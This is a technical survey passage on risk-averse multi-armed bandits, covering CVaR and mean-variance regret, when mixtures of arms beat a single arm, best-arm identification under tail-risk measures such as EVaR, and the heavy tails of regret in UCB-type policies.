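All the policies so far apply CVaR to an arm's rewards. Tan and Weng instead measure an arm by its mean and apply CVaR to the total regret of a run, so that the player minimises average regret over the unluckiest runs. Their *CVaR-Regret Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits* shows that UCB and other standard policies, with suitable settings, have guarantees for this measure that match those for expected regret.

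*Instantiating Bayesian CVaR lower bounds in Interactive Decision Making Problems* (Bongole, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2026) gives a lower bound for the same kind of measure. It considers two arms with normally distributed rewards of variance 1, each equally likely to be the better arm. The worst runs therefore reflect chance in both which arm is better and the rewards drawn. For a suitable gap between the arms, average regret over the worst 5 per cent of runs is at least 0.19√T for any policy. The paper's lower bound for average regret over all runs is 0.074√T. At 10,000 rounds, the two bounds are about 19 and 7.

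The order √T was already certain, because average regret over the worst runs cannot be lower than average regret over all runs. Bongole and colleagues add an explicit dependence on the fraction of worst runs the player considers. Their constant is at most about 0.19 however small that fraction is, so the bound does not rule out far larger regret in the very worst runs.

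## Whether the best protected policy stays with one arm

Regret measures how far a policy falls short of what a player who knew every arm's distribution could have achieved. When only the mean counts, that player gains nothing by switching away from the arm with the highest mean, because each pull adds its own expected reward regardless of earlier pulls. Most regret figures for protected policies also use a single arm as the benchmark, but choose the one with the best risk score instead of the highest mean.

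Playing one arm throughout is best if the player scores each pull separately. If the player scores all the rewards of a run together, the value of the next reward can depend on the earlier ones, and staying with one arm may no longer be best. Two other benchmarks can then be more demanding: a fixed mixture, which plays each arm in a set share of the rounds, and an adaptive policy, which also reacts to the rewards as they arrive.

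*No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits* (2015) distinguishes these benchmarks for a player who cares only about the largest single reward. Suppose there are two rounds and two arms, one that always pays 1 and another that pays 3 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The expected largest reward is 1 if the player pulls the first arm twice, 1.53 if they pull the second twice and 1.6 if they pull each once. The paper still measures regret against the best single arm, on the grounds that this is often a strong enough baseline.

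### Two rounds in which switching helps

Vakili and Zhao give a mean-variance example with two rounds, ρ = 1 and two arms with normally distributed rewards. The first arm has mean 0 and variance 1, and the second has mean 1 and variance 2.1. Their mean-variances are 1 and 1.1, and lower is better, so Vakili and Zhao treat the first arm as the best single choice. Playing it twice gives a total score of 1. An adaptive policy that starts with the first arm and switches to the second after a reward of at least 0.5 does better, with a score of about 0.66.

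However, playing the second arm twice does better than either. The score of a run measures variance around the run's own average, so for two rewards x and y it is (x − y)²/2 − x − y. The expected score is 1 for the first arm and 2.1 − 2 = 0.1 for the second.

The conclusion still holds if the player starts with the second arm. After a first reward of x, the expected score is (x² + 1)/2 − x if the player then chooses the first arm, and ((x − 1)² + 2.1)/2 − x − 1 if the player stays with the second. The first arm is better when x is below 0.05, because a low second reward then keeps the variance down. A player who starts with the second arm and switches only in that case scores about −0.12 on average, which is better than staying with either arm throughout.

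*A General Approach to Multi-Armed Bandits Under Risk Criteria* (Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi, 2018) describes the same effect for CVaR, the average of the worst fraction α of rewards. With two rounds and α below one half, CVaR is the smaller of the two rewards. Suppose arm A gives 5 or 2 with equal probability, and arm B gives 5 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | Average of the smaller reward |
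|---|---|
| A twice | 2.75 |
| B twice | 2.81 |
| A first, then B after a 5 or A after a 2 | 2.875 |

After a 5, the smaller of the two rewards always equals the second, so the player does best with B, which has the higher mean. After a 2, a second reward of 5 is no better than another 2, so the player does best with A, which never pays 0. The best policy here starts with A, although A's mean is 3.5 and B's is 3.75. This is a counterexample to the claim by Cassel and colleagues that the best policy starts with the arm that has the highest mean.

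### How much switching can gain over a long run

The gain from reacting to rewards can be small over a long run. For mean-variance on a fixed problem with a clear best arm, Vakili and Zhao prove that the best adaptive policy improves on the best single arm by at most

largest variance × (1 + sum over worse arms of d² / gap)

in total, where d is the difference between an arm's mean and the best arm's. In the running example at ρ = 10 this is 9 × (1 + 0.04/6.64), or about 9, however many rounds the player has. MV-LCB's regret after 10,000 rounds was about 25,100, so a stronger benchmark would hardly change it. When the arms nearly tie, the limit is of order ln T instead.

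Cassel and colleagues extend this kind of result to many criteria. They describe a run by its empirical distribution, which gives the fraction of rewards at or below each value. A function U turns this distribution into a score, and the player maximizes the expected score. Any fixed criterion that ignores the order of the rewards can be written this way, but a floor on the running total cannot, because it depends on when the losses occur.

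Their main condition, stability, has two parts:

1. U is continuous on the set of all mixtures of the arms' distributions, so a small change in the distribution causes only a small change in the score.
2. With enough pulls, each arm's empirical distribution approaches its true distribution.

Both parts depend on how one measures the distance between distributions. For CVaR, Cassel and colleagues use a distance that accounts for the average size of losses as well as their frequency. With this distance, CVaR is stable whenever every arm's average loss is finite.

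Under stability, some fixed mixture does as well in the long run as any adaptive policy. The proof tracks the share of rounds a policy gives each arm. These shares may keep changing, but there is always a sequence of later and later rounds along which they converge. Along that sequence, the empirical distribution of all rewards approaches the mixture with the limiting shares, and by continuity its score approaches that mixture's score. The policy therefore cannot keep outperforming the best mixture in the long run.

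Stability alone does not rule out adaptive policies that gain from reacting early in a run. It also does not cover the loss-averse player described earlier whose utility depends on the total reward divided by √T. As T grows, chance fluctuations vanish from the average reward but not from this ratio, so reacting to the total stays worthwhile however long the run.

### When the best mixture is a single arm

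A score is quasiconvex if no mixture of two distributions scores higher than the better of the two. If the score is also stable, playing a single arm is therefore the best choice in the long run.

CVaR meets this condition because it is the maximum over x of x − (average shortfall below x)/α. For any fixed x, the value of this expression for a mixture is the weighted average of its values for the individual arms. Each of those values is at most that arm's CVaR, so the mixture's CVaR cannot exceed the weighted average of the arms' CVaRs.

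The risky and steady arms both have a CVaR of 0.75 at α = 0.8. If a player divides the rounds equally between them, the worst 80 per cent of rewards consist of −8 and −1 with probability 0.05 each, +1 with probability 0.45 and +2 with probability 0.25. Their average is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so the mixture has a lower CVaR than either arm alone.

Alternating between arms does not bring the benefit of spreading money across investments, because the player still receives every loss in full.

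Mean-variance and entropic risk also satisfy the condition. For mean-variance, exploration risk is the extra penalty on a mixture of arms with different means. Cassel and colleagues also list the Sharpe ratio as quasiconvex, but this can fail if every arm's mean is below the target return. Take their version,

(mean − target) / √(variance + 0.01),

with a target of 0, and two arms that always pay −1 and −3. They score −10 and −30, while an equal mixture scores about −2. As noted earlier, more variance raises a ratio of this kind when the mean is negative.

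### One UCB rule for many criteria

The U-UCB rule, whose CVaR version appeared in the previous section, applies to any score for which two constants, B and a, are known. B limits how fast the score can change, so that if two distributions are a distance D apart, their scores differ by at most B(D + D^q), where q is at least 1. The constant a describes how fast the estimates improve, so that after N pulls, the chance that an arm's empirical distribution is at least D away from the true one is at most 2e^(−aND²).

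The policy plays the arm with the highest value of

estimated score + 2B × the larger of r^(1/2) and r^(q/2), where r = C ln t / (aN) and C > 2.

For CVaR with unbounded, light-tailed rewards, q = 2. The bonus is then proportional to r when r exceeds 1 and to √r otherwise, so the policy explores more in the early rounds than UCB1 would with the same constants.

On a fixed problem with K arms and a clear best one, U-UCB's total regret against the best adaptive policy is at most of order K√(T ln(KT)). The bound improves to K² ln(KT) for smooth scores, which change almost linearly when the distribution changes slightly. Cassel and colleagues suspect that the factor K² could be reduced to K or K ln K, and they leave lower bounds as an open question.

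Much of the difference between √T and ln T comes from chance in the run's score, even if the policy makes no mistakes. If a player always plays the risky arm and is scored by CVaR at α = 0.1, the run scores −8 when more than a tenth of the payoffs are −8, and higher when fewer are. Luck can therefore raise the score above −8 but not lower it, and the expected score is about −8 + 12/√T. At 10,000 rounds, that is 0.12 per round above −8, or 1,200 in total. At α = 0.2, good and bad luck change the score by equal amounts, so they almost cancel.

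### Criteria that favour a mixture

Cassel and colleagues knew of no established risk criterion that was not linear, convex or quasiconvex. Tatlı, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Bandits*, identified several among measures of variability. They study distortion risk measures, which for rewards of at least zero have the form

score = area under h(probability that the reward exceeds x), over all x ≥ 0.

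The distortion function h changes the weight of good and bad outcomes. When h(u) = u, the score is the mean. For CVaR of the worst outcomes, h is 0 up to 1 − α and then rises linearly to 1.

A longer version, *Preference-centric Bandits* (Tatlı, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), shows how the shape of h affects the benchmark. If h is convex, as it is for CVaR, some single arm is at least as good as every mixture. This is because a mixture's probability of exceeding any x is the weighted average of its arms' probabilities, and the value of a convex h at an average is at most the average of its values. For every strictly concave h, there is a set of arms for which a mixture does better than any single arm.

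Gini deviation, with h(u) = u(1 − u), is a simple case. It equals half the average distance between two independent rewards, and the player here wants it to be high. If an arm gives a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its Gini deviation is p(1 − p).

| Choice | Probability of a 1 | Gini deviation |
|---|---|---|
| First arm only | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Second arm only | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| First arm in 80% of rounds, second in 20% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
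| Each arm in half the rounds | 0.65 | 0.2275 |

A policy that settles on the first arm has no regret against the best single arm, but it loses 0.01 per round against the best mixture, or 100 over 10,000 rounds. Mixing helps only with suitable shares, since an equal division is worse than the first arm alone.

Tatlı and colleagues give volatility trading and unpredictable security patrols as cases where a player wants variable rewards, which is the opposite of guarding against losses. If the player instead wants a low Gini deviation, h changes sign and becomes convex, so the best policy can again stay with one arm.

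Their list of criteria for which a single arm is best covers only arms that pay 0 or 1. The list includes a measure they call CVaR, which averages the best outcomes. With other payoffs, a mixture of arms can score higher on this measure than any single arm. Suppose one arm always pays 1, another pays 3 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 0, and the measure averages the best half of the rewards. The arms score 1 and 1.5, but using the second arm in two rounds out of three and the first in the rest scores 1.67.

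### Learning and tracking a mixture

To find the best mixture, a policy must estimate each arm's whole distribution. There are infinitely many possible mixtures, so Tatlı and colleagues compare only those on a grid, with shares in steps of ε.

Their first policy explores and then commits. It plays all arms equally often, uses the rewards to score each mixture on the grid and selects the best. In the remaining rounds it brings the arms' shares of all pulls as close as possible to the selected mixture. An arm that has already exceeded its share gets no more pulls. To set the length of the exploration phase, the player must know the gap between the best two mixtures on the grid, which is rarely the case.

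The second policy is a form of UCB and doesn't need this gap. After some initial pulls of every arm, it gives each mixture the highest score plausible under the data and selects the mixture with the highest score. It then plays the arm furthest below its target share. If the target shares are 80 and 20 per cent and the arms have had 780 and 220 of the first 1,000 pulls, the first arm is 20 pulls short, so the policy plays it next. When several mixtures tie, the policy keeps its previous choice if it can, because switching between two good mixtures can produce a third, worse one.

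Both policies need to know T. *Preference-centric Bandits* adds another policy that does not. It starts with a coarse grid and refines it around the best mixture found so far. This also avoids searching a fine grid over all arms at once, which would grow exponentially with the number of arms.

Designing a policy to learn mixtures weakens its guarantees even when one arm is best. When the objective is the plain mean and rewards are 0 or 1, the UCB-type policy's bound on total regret is of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors, compared with ln T for UCB1. The explore-then-commit policy achieves ln T, but only if the gap is known.

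For Gini deviation, the bounds depend on how fast the gap between the best two mixtures on the grid shrinks as ε falls. If it shrinks as ε², which is typical when the best mixture uses both arms, the conference paper's formulas give total regret of order T^(2/3) for both policies, up to logarithmic factors. These formulas rely on the fact that small errors in the shares barely lower the score near the best mixture. In the example, using the first arm in 70 per cent of rounds instead of 80 lowers the score by 0.0025. The longer version does not use this property, and its formulas give T^(4/5) for the explore-then-commit policy and T^(5/6) for the UCB-type policy. No general lower bound shows whether regret must grow this fast.

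In simulations with the two arms above, averaged over 1,000 runs, the UCB-type policy had lower regret than the explore-then-commit policy at every horizon tested. It also beat equal sampling. The test favored the UCB-type policy because the policy had to play each arm in at least a tenth of the rounds, and the best mixture uses each arm in at least a fifth. If playing only one arm had been best, this much forced exploration would have caused regret proportional to T.

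### What "low regret" leaves out

Depending on the criterion, a claim of low regret can rest on too weak a benchmark. The following long-run benchmarks apply when the player scores all the rewards of a run together.

| Criterion | Best long-run choice |
|---|---|
| Mean, with or without a loss weight | one arm |
| Mean-variance, CVaR, VaR, entropic risk | one arm |
| Sharpe ratio | one arm if any arm's mean reaches the target, otherwise possibly a mixture |
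| Prospect theory's probability weights | possibly a mixture |
| High Gini deviation | possibly a mixture |

For CVaR the single-arm benchmark is sound, but the usual way of adding up regret can understate a policy's regret. The CVaR figures in the previous section are the number of pulls of a worse arm times its gap, which leaves out the drop in CVaR caused by mixing arms. At α = 0.8, where the risky and steady arms tie, any division of the pulls between them has zero regret by this count, but an equal division lowers the CVaR of the whole run by 0.125, or 1,250 over 10,000 rounds. At α = 0.2, UCB1's regret of 19,700 would rise to about 22,900 if CVaR were calculated over all its rewards together.

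Under prospect theory, the extra weight on rare gains can make a mixture better than either arm alone. Suppose one arm always pays 14 and another pays 1,000 with probability 0.001. With the weight function used earlier (η = 0.61), their distorted values are 14 and 14.5. If the player divides the rounds equally between them and judges all the rewards together, the distorted value is 15.3. W-UCB scores each arm separately, so it would settle on the second arm. Its regret would be low by its own definition, but its distorted value would be about 0.8 per round below that of the equal mixture.

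## Finding the best arm under a risk criterion

In best-arm identification, the player samples the arms to find the best one, and the rewards collected along the way do not count. Searching for a planting date in a crop simulator is an example, because a bad simulated harvest harms nobody. The best arm can be the one with the highest mean or the one ranked first under any risk criterion.

*Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) distinguishes two forms of the problem. With fixed confidence, the player sets an acceptable probability of error, δ, and tries to stay within it using as few pulls as possible on average. With a fixed budget, the player has a set number of pulls and tries to minimize the probability of error.

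### Why low regret leaves weak evidence

A policy that keeps regret low soon stops pulling the arms that look worse, so it learns little more about them. In the running example, a policy with the least possible mean regret pulls the steady arm only about 9 ln T times. The table shows the gap between the two means in standard errors of the estimated difference.

| Rounds | Least possible regret | Equal division of pulls |
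|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.7 | 46 |

The probability that N pulls of an arm give a misleading estimate shrinks exponentially in N. If N grows only with ln T, the probability of choosing the wrong arm as best falls as a power of T, whereas dividing the pulls equally among the arms makes it fall exponentially in T.

UCB1 explores so much in this example that the shortage takes a long time to appear. After a million rounds it has pulled the steady arm about 43,000 times, and its evidence is as strong as under equal division. The problem is worse for an efficient protected policy, because the arm it rarely pulls is the one with the severe losses. At α = 0.2, a policy with the least possible CVaR regret pulls the risky arm about 275 times in 10,000 rounds and 410 times in a million, so the extra 990,000 rounds add only about 14 payoffs of −8.

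Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan (2020), in *Constrained regret minimization for multi-criterion multi-armed bandits*, found the same conflict in a problem with a limit on CVaR. Their policy chooses arms much as the CVaR-TS policy described earlier does, but uses confidence bounds instead of random draws, and at the end it reports whether any arm met the limit. The number of wrong pulls grows as ln T. If some arm does meet the limit, the probability that the policy wrongly reports that none does is at most 1/T. A small change would make this probability fall as a higher power of 1/T, but would increase regret by a constant factor. No policy with such low regret can make the probability fall exponentially.

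### How many pulls the example takes

After N pulls of each arm, the difference between the two averages has a variance of (9 + 0.36)/N. When N is about 940, the gap of 0.2 equals two standard errors, and the player names the wrong arm about 2 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives the following figures for other criteria.

| Criterion | Best arm | Gap | Pulls of each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
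| Mean | risky | 0.2 | 940 |
| Losses weighted by 1.2 | risky | 0.06 | 13,900 |
| Losses weighted by 2 | steady | 0.5 | 480 |
| Losses weighted by 10 | steady | 6.1 | 66 |
| Mean-variance, ρ = 10 | steady | 6.64 | 270 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | steady | 3 | 104 |

Doubling the weight on losses multiplies the gap by 2.5 but the standard error by only 1.8, so the player needs about half as many pulls. A weight of 1.2 makes the task much harder because the gap is small.

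Discovering that the risky arm can lose 8 is even quicker, since the chance of 44 pulls without such a loss is 0.9^44, or just under 1 per cent. A record with no losses is much weaker evidence that an arm is safe, because an arm that lost 8 once in a hundred pulls would get through 44 pulls without a loss 64 per cent of the time.

### When the loss is too rare to see

Guarding against losses can also make the best arm far harder to find. Suppose a third arm gives a reward of +1 with probability 0.999 and −8 with probability 0.001. Its mean is 0.991, and about 50 pulls of each arm separate it from the steady arm's mean of 0.8 by two standard errors.

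A player who judges arms by CVaR at α = 0.002 should prefer the steady arm, which scores −1, to the third arm, which scores −3.5. But separating these scores takes about 13,000 pulls of the third arm, and it takes about 4,600 just to see one loss of 8 with 99 per cent probability. There is a 95 per cent chance that the first 50 pulls show no loss. The third arm then looks as if it always returns +1, so the player would name it as the safer one.

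### Ruling out a rival description

Garivier and Kaufmann derived the minimum number of pulls that any policy needs to identify the best arm with a given confidence. For example, a player choosing between a risky arm and a steady arm can safely name the risky arm as the one with the higher mean only after the data have made implausible all the payoff probabilities under which the steady arm would be best.

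A pull of an arm adds evidence against a rival at an average rate equal to the KL divergence between the arm's true distribution and the one in the rival description. The best sampling plan divides the pulls so that evidence against the hardest rival builds up as fast as possible:

Each way of dividing the pulls among the arms is scored against every rival bandit problem. The score is the sum, over all arms, of the arm's share of the pulls times the KL divergence from its true reward distribution to its distribution in the rival problem. Each division is then rated by its lowest score across all rivals, and 1/T\* is the highest rating that any division achieves.

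Garivier and Kaufmann call T\* the characteristic time of the problem, and they prove that

expected number of pulls ≥ T\* × kl(δ, 1 − δ).

The last factor is the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities δ and 1 − δ. It is 2.65 when the error probability δ is 5 per cent and 4.5 when it is 1 per cent, and it is close to ln(1/δ) when δ is small.

Their paper covers arms whose distributions depend on one unknown number, but the same argument works for broader classes. If the player knows only that rewards lie between −8 and +2, the running example gives these values.

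| Criterion | T\* | Least expected pulls, δ = 5% | Share for the risky arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 690 | 1,830 | 86% |
| Losses counted double | 290 | 770 | 77% |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 65 | 170 | 58% |

When the goal is to find the arm with the highest mean, the alternative that is hardest to distinguish from the true problem has the risky arm losing in 11.7 per cent of pulls instead of 10, and the steady arm losing in 8.5 per cent. Both means are then about 0.83. Most pulls go to the risky arm because its payoffs vary more.

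For CVaR, in the rival model that is hardest to rule out, the risky arm loses 8 in only 5.6 per cent of pulls. The steady arm, which has never lost 8, has a 1.2 per cent chance of doing so. The player can rule this out only by pulling the steady arm. Identifying the safe arm therefore requires evidence about both arms, and the steady arm's share of the pulls rises from 14 to 42 per cent.

For the third arm against the steady one, T\* is about 97 under the mean and about 7,000 under CVaR at α = 0.002.

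### Track-and-Stop

The best way to divide pulls among the arms depends on the arms' distributions, which the player is trying to learn. Garivier and Kaufmann's Track-and-Stop policy estimates this division as it pulls the arms.

1. Compute the best shares as if the current estimates were exact.
2. If any arm has had fewer than √t − K/2 pulls after t rounds with K arms, play the one with the fewest. Otherwise play the arm that is furthest behind its share.
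3. Compare how well the data fit the best description in which the leading arm is best with how well they fit the best description in which another arm is. Stop when the logarithm of this ratio exceeds a threshold, and name the leading arm.

The forced pulls in the second step keep the policy from abandoning an arm because of bad early estimates. They seldom matter in practice, but without them the policy might never stop when the second-best and third-best arms tie.

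For rewards of 0 or 1, the threshold ln(2t(K − 1)/δ) keeps the probability of error below δ. As δ goes to zero, the expected number of pulls divided by ln(1/δ) approaches T\*, so no policy can do better in the limit. At ordinary values of δ, the number of pulls is well above the lower bound. In the running example, if the player knows each arm's two payoffs, the search for the higher mean would stop after about 8,800 pulls at δ = 5 per cent, almost five times the lower bound. A threshold of ln((ln t + 1)/δ) would reduce this to about 3,600. Garivier and Kaufmann had no proof for that threshold, but they found that even it was too cautious in their simulations.

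Their simulations used δ = 10 per cent and two sets of arms paying 0 or 1, one with success rates of 0.5, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.4. The new stopping test clearly reduced the number of pulls. A simpler policy that plays all remaining arms equally often and eliminates arms with the same kind of test needed almost as few pulls as Track-and-Stop, so much of the saving came from the stopping test.

Exact ties are a harder problem. At α = 0.8 the risky and steady arms have the same CVaR, so T\* is infinite and the policy has no basis for stopping. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (Truong, 2025) changes the stopping rule so that the policy can return any one of several equally good arms, but the player must know in advance how many arms are tied. A player who doesn't know this can instead accept any arm whose score is within a small margin of the best.

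### Tail-risk measures

*Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* (Agrawal, Koolen and Juneja, 2020) extends the lower bound and Track-and-Stop to VaR, CVaR and weighted sums of CVaR and the mean. The method allows heavy-tailed rewards.

For CVaR, the player must supply a bound on a moment of the rewards, which limits how heavy their tails can be. Without such a bound, no number of pulls is enough. If the steady arm also had a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 million, its CVaR at α = 0.2 would fall by about 50, but a thousand pulls would reveal the change with a probability of only 0.1 per cent. Rarer and larger losses make such a change even harder to detect, so the characteristic time has no upper limit. The same problem affects the mean, which this change would lower by 10.

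VaR avoids the problem because it does not depend on the size of losses beyond the threshold. However, its estimate is unstable when few payoffs lie near the threshold. At α = 0.09, the risky arm's VaR is −8 only because its loss probability of 0.1 is slightly above α. Confirming at two standard errors that the loss probability exceeds α takes about 3,600 pulls of that arm, compared with about 144 at α = 0.05.

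Tan and colleagues describe policies for VaR in both forms of the problem, including one that seeks the highest mean among arms whose VaR meets a limit. In 2022 they found much less work on identifying the best arm under risk criteria than on regret, and nearly all of the identification work was about VaR and CVaR.

### Entropic value at risk

Ahmadipour and Garivier (2025), in *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits*, added a more cautious criterion, entropic value at risk (EVaR). An arm's EVaR at level α is the lowest mean the arm could have under any distribution whose KL divergence from the arm's own is at most ln(1/α). CVaR is likewise the lowest mean under any distribution that multiplies no payoff's probability by more than 1/α.

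At α = 0.2, CVaR can therefore raise the risky arm's loss probability from 0.1 to at most 0.5, which gives a score of −3. EVaR can raise it to about 0.865, which gives −6.6. The steady arm scores 0 under CVaR and −0.7 under EVaR. An arm's EVaR is never higher than its CVaR at the same level. In the running example, the steady arm is better at every α below 0.997 under EVaR, but only below 0.8 under CVaR.

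EVaR is calculated from entropic risk by subtracting ln(1/α)/β from the entropic score at each value of the caution parameter β and taking the highest result. The player therefore chooses α instead of β, and doubling every payoff doubles the EVaR score without changing the ranking of the arms.

Ahmadipour and Garivier's policy follows Track-and-Stop and works for any rewards between 0 and 1. In every round it computes how far the leading arm's distribution would have to move to become worse than some common value, and how far each other arm's would have to move to become better than it. They state the problem in terms of losses, so computing the distance for the leading arm is a convex optimization problem, which a computer can solve reliably. The problem for the other arms is not convex, but it becomes manageable as a search over β that solves a convex problem at each step.

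The expected number of pulls matches the lower bound as δ goes to zero. The stopping threshold after n pulls is ln((K − 1)/δ) + 3 ln(n + 1) + 2. With two arms, 1,000 pulls and an error probability δ of 5 per cent, the threshold is 25.7, nearly ten times the 2.65 in the lower bound. The policy could therefore need far more pulls than the minimum at ordinary error levels, and the paper reports no experiments to show how many.

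### When the same arm is best either way

Sometimes the player can ignore the risk criterion and look for the best mean. Ahmadipour and Garivier prove that this works for EVaR when all arms belong to the same one-parameter exponential family, such as arms that pay 0 or 1, arms with Poisson rewards, or normal arms with the same known variance. Within such a family, one number determines both the mean and the EVaR, and the two rise together. Agrawal and colleagues make the same observation for their tail-risk measures.

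This result doesn't apply to the risky and steady arms because their possible payoffs differ. If both arms paid either +2 or −8, the one that lost less often would have the higher mean, and the other would not rank higher under any loss weight or CVaR level.

Mean-variance is an exception. An arm that paid −8 in 95 per cent of pulls would have a mean of −7.5 and a variance of 4.75, compared with a variance of 9 for the risky arm. At any ρ below 0.5, the criterion would rank this almost certain loss above the risky arm.

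### A fixed budget and no knowledge of the tails

The player often has no reliable limit on how heavy the tails are. *Statistically Robust, Risk-Averse Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) shows that policies built around such a limit can perform inconsistently when it is wrong. In *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards*, Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan (2019) proposed a fixed-budget method that ranks arms by a weighted sum of mean and CVaR and needs neither this limit nor the gaps between arms as input.

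The method is a form of successive rejects. It divides the budget into K − 1 phases, plays all remaining arms equally often in each phase, and drops the arm with the worst estimate at the end of it. To keep a few extreme payoffs from dominating the CVaR estimate, it clips every payoff to between −n^q and n^q after n pulls, where q is below one half. Because the limit grows with n, the distortion from clipping eventually disappears. (For the mean, the method leaves extreme payoffs out of the sum instead.)

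With q = 0.3, the limit is about 4 after 100 pulls, so the method counts a loss of 8 as a loss of 4. It counts the loss in full only after 1,024 pulls. A larger q removes this distortion sooner, but extreme payoffs then add more noise to the estimate.

The upper bound on the probability of error falls as e^(−γT^(1−r)), where γ depends on the arms, and r, which lies between 0 and 1, depends on how fast the clipping limits grow. With r = 0.5, a budget 100 times as large multiplies the exponent by 10. If the player knew a limit on the tails and the smallest gap, they could fix the clipping limit in advance, and the same increase in budget would multiply the exponent by 100. The bound holds only above a minimum budget, which depends on the unknown tails and gaps. The answer therefore becomes reliable eventually, but the player cannot tell when, which is why the method does not contradict the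 impossibility result for fixed confidence.

Kagrecha and colleagues tested the method on ten arms with random losses, five of them heavy-tailed. One arm had a mean loss of 0.9 and the others 1. Over 50,000 runs for each budget, the method's error rate was almost the same as that of one that was given the tail limit and the gap. This held both for the mean and for CVaR over the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. But the same arm was best under both criteria, so the test did not cover cases where they conflict.

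A second test compared arms on mean loss alone. A heavy-tailed arm had a mean of 1.0, and an arm with lighter tails had a mean of 0.9. Dropping extreme losses made the heavy-tailed arm look better than it was, and the method did visibly worse than its informed rival when the limit grew as n^0.4 or n^0.5. The difference disappeared when the limit grew as n^0.7. A cautious player should therefore let the limit grow quickly, because a low limit excludes the severe losses that the player wants to avoid.

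The theory of fixed budgets is less complete than that of fixed confidence, even for the mean. *Open Problem* (2023) notes that the upper and lower bounds match for fixed confidence, but that what is optimal for a fixed budget is still unsettled. One difficulty is how to divide the pulls. In the running example, a player who knew that the standard deviations were 3 and 0.6 could divide the pulls 5 to 1 and separate the means by two standard errors after about 1,300 pulls in total, instead of 1,870 with equal division. A player who doesn't know them has to use part of the budget to estimate them. Komiyama, Jang and Honda, in *Rate-optimal Design for Anytime Best Arm Identification*, give a policy for the mean whose worst-case performance is within a constant factor of the best possible.

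## Rare but very large regret, and the price of insuring against it

Mean regret averages over all of a policy's possible runs, but a player often gets only one. Two policies with the same mean regret can differ greatly in how often a run has very large regret, and this risk remains even if the player ranks arms by their means and has no aversion to losses. The regret of a single run, again leaving out luck in the payoffs, is the gap times the number of pulls of the worse arm in that run. The regret tail is the probability that this regret is very large.

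### How a bad start becomes a long mistake

*The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* (2011) describes how runs with very large regret arise. Usually the average payoffs soon rank the arms correctly, and regret stays of order ln T. Occasionally the best arm starts with poor payoffs, so the policy switches to another arm and rarely tries the best one again. It therefore gets almost no evidence of its mistake.

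The opposite mistake, overrating a worse arm, corrects itself because the policy keeps pulling that arm and the new payoffs bring its average down. Fan and Glynn proved that in runs with very large regret, the average payoffs of the worse arms are close to their true means, so the error lies in the estimate of the best arm.

Two arms with normally distributed payoffs show how long the mistake can last. Both payoffs have a variance of 1, and their means are 0.1 and 0. A UCB policy designed for this variance adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / N) to each arm's average payoff.

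Suppose the policy has pulled the best arm once and received a reward of −4. The other arm's index soon settles near 0, so the policy next pulls the best arm when that arm's index, −4 + √(2 ln t), reaches 0, at about round 3,000 (e^8).

| First payoff of the best arm | Next pull of that arm | Chance of a first payoff this low |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | round 90 | 1 in 1,000 |
| −4 | round 3,000 | 1 in 48,000 |
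| −5 | round 270,000 | 1 in 6 million |

A first payoff of −y delays the next pull until about round e^(y²/2), and the chance of a payoff that low is roughly e^(−y²/2). A delay of x rounds therefore has a probability of about 1/x, apart from factors that change slowly. Several moderately poor payoffs in a row can cause the same delay, and their probability falls at the same rate.

### The 1/x tail

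Fan and Glynn proved that policies tuned to the lowest mean regret, which attain the Lai-Robbins bound, cannot avoid this rate. For normal arms with a known variance, and for most other continuous families with one unknown parameter,

probability that regret exceeds x ≈ 1/x

for all x between a small power of T and a fixed fraction of T. The symbol ≈ means that the logarithms of the two sides have a ratio close to 1 for long horizons. The result holds on every problem in the family, including easy ones.

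A regret of x with probability p adds px to the mean, so a logarithmic mean limits how heavy the tail can be. Tuning a policy for the lowest mean regret makes its tail about as heavy as this limit allows.

Typical runs don't show this. For the two normal arms above, the limit theorems that Fan and Glynn quote give a regret of about 184 after 10,000 rounds, with a standard deviation of about 86. A run that stops choosing the best arm almost from the start has a regret of nearly 1,000.

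The tail matters more to a player who would rather have several small regrets than one large one with the same total. Such a player might minimize the mean of regret raised to a power p above 1. For the policies in the theorem, this mean grows at least roughly as fast as T^(p−1). The mean square of regret thus grows about as fast as T, although mean regret grows only as ln T.

With a very narrow bonus, typical and average regret differ even more. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) considers a rule with (ln ln T)^0.51 in place of √(2 ln T). Its regret in a typical run is of order (ln ln T)^1.02, far below ln T. But by the single-pull calculation, the chance of neglecting the best arm for the whole run falls more slowly than any power of 1/T, so mean regret is almost linear in T.

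### Bad starts for the risky arm

In the running example the risky arm has the higher mean, and a bad start consists of payoffs of −8. Consider KL-UCB, a policy tuned to the Lai-Robbins bound. It scores an arm by the highest mean of any distribution that is still plausible, meaning that its KL divergence from the arm's record is at most ln t / N. If the player knows that payoffs lie between −8 and +2 and the risky arm has returned −8 in all of its first k pulls, its index is

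2 − 10 / t^(1/k).

After k losses of −8 and no other returns, the risky arm's index exceeds the steady arm's mean of 0.8 once t passes 8.33^k. If every attempt loses, the policy therefore tries the risky arm again at about rounds 8, 70, 580, 4,800 and 40,000. Each further loss has probability 0.1 and makes the wait 8.33 times as long, so the chance of regret above x falls as x^(−1.09).

Fan and Glynn found that the tail of the regret distribution is usually lighter than 1/x when an arm has a positive chance of its worst possible payoff. For two arms that pay 1 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, and 0 otherwise, the tail's exponent is −1.36, compared with −1 for a 1/x tail. The exponent approaches −1 as the two means get closer.

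UCB1 is much safer in the running example. It would stop playing the risky arm until round 10,000 only if that arm started about as badly as 20 straight losses of 8. The wide bonus that protects UCB1 from bad starts also raises its mean regret to 690, when the least possible is about 17.

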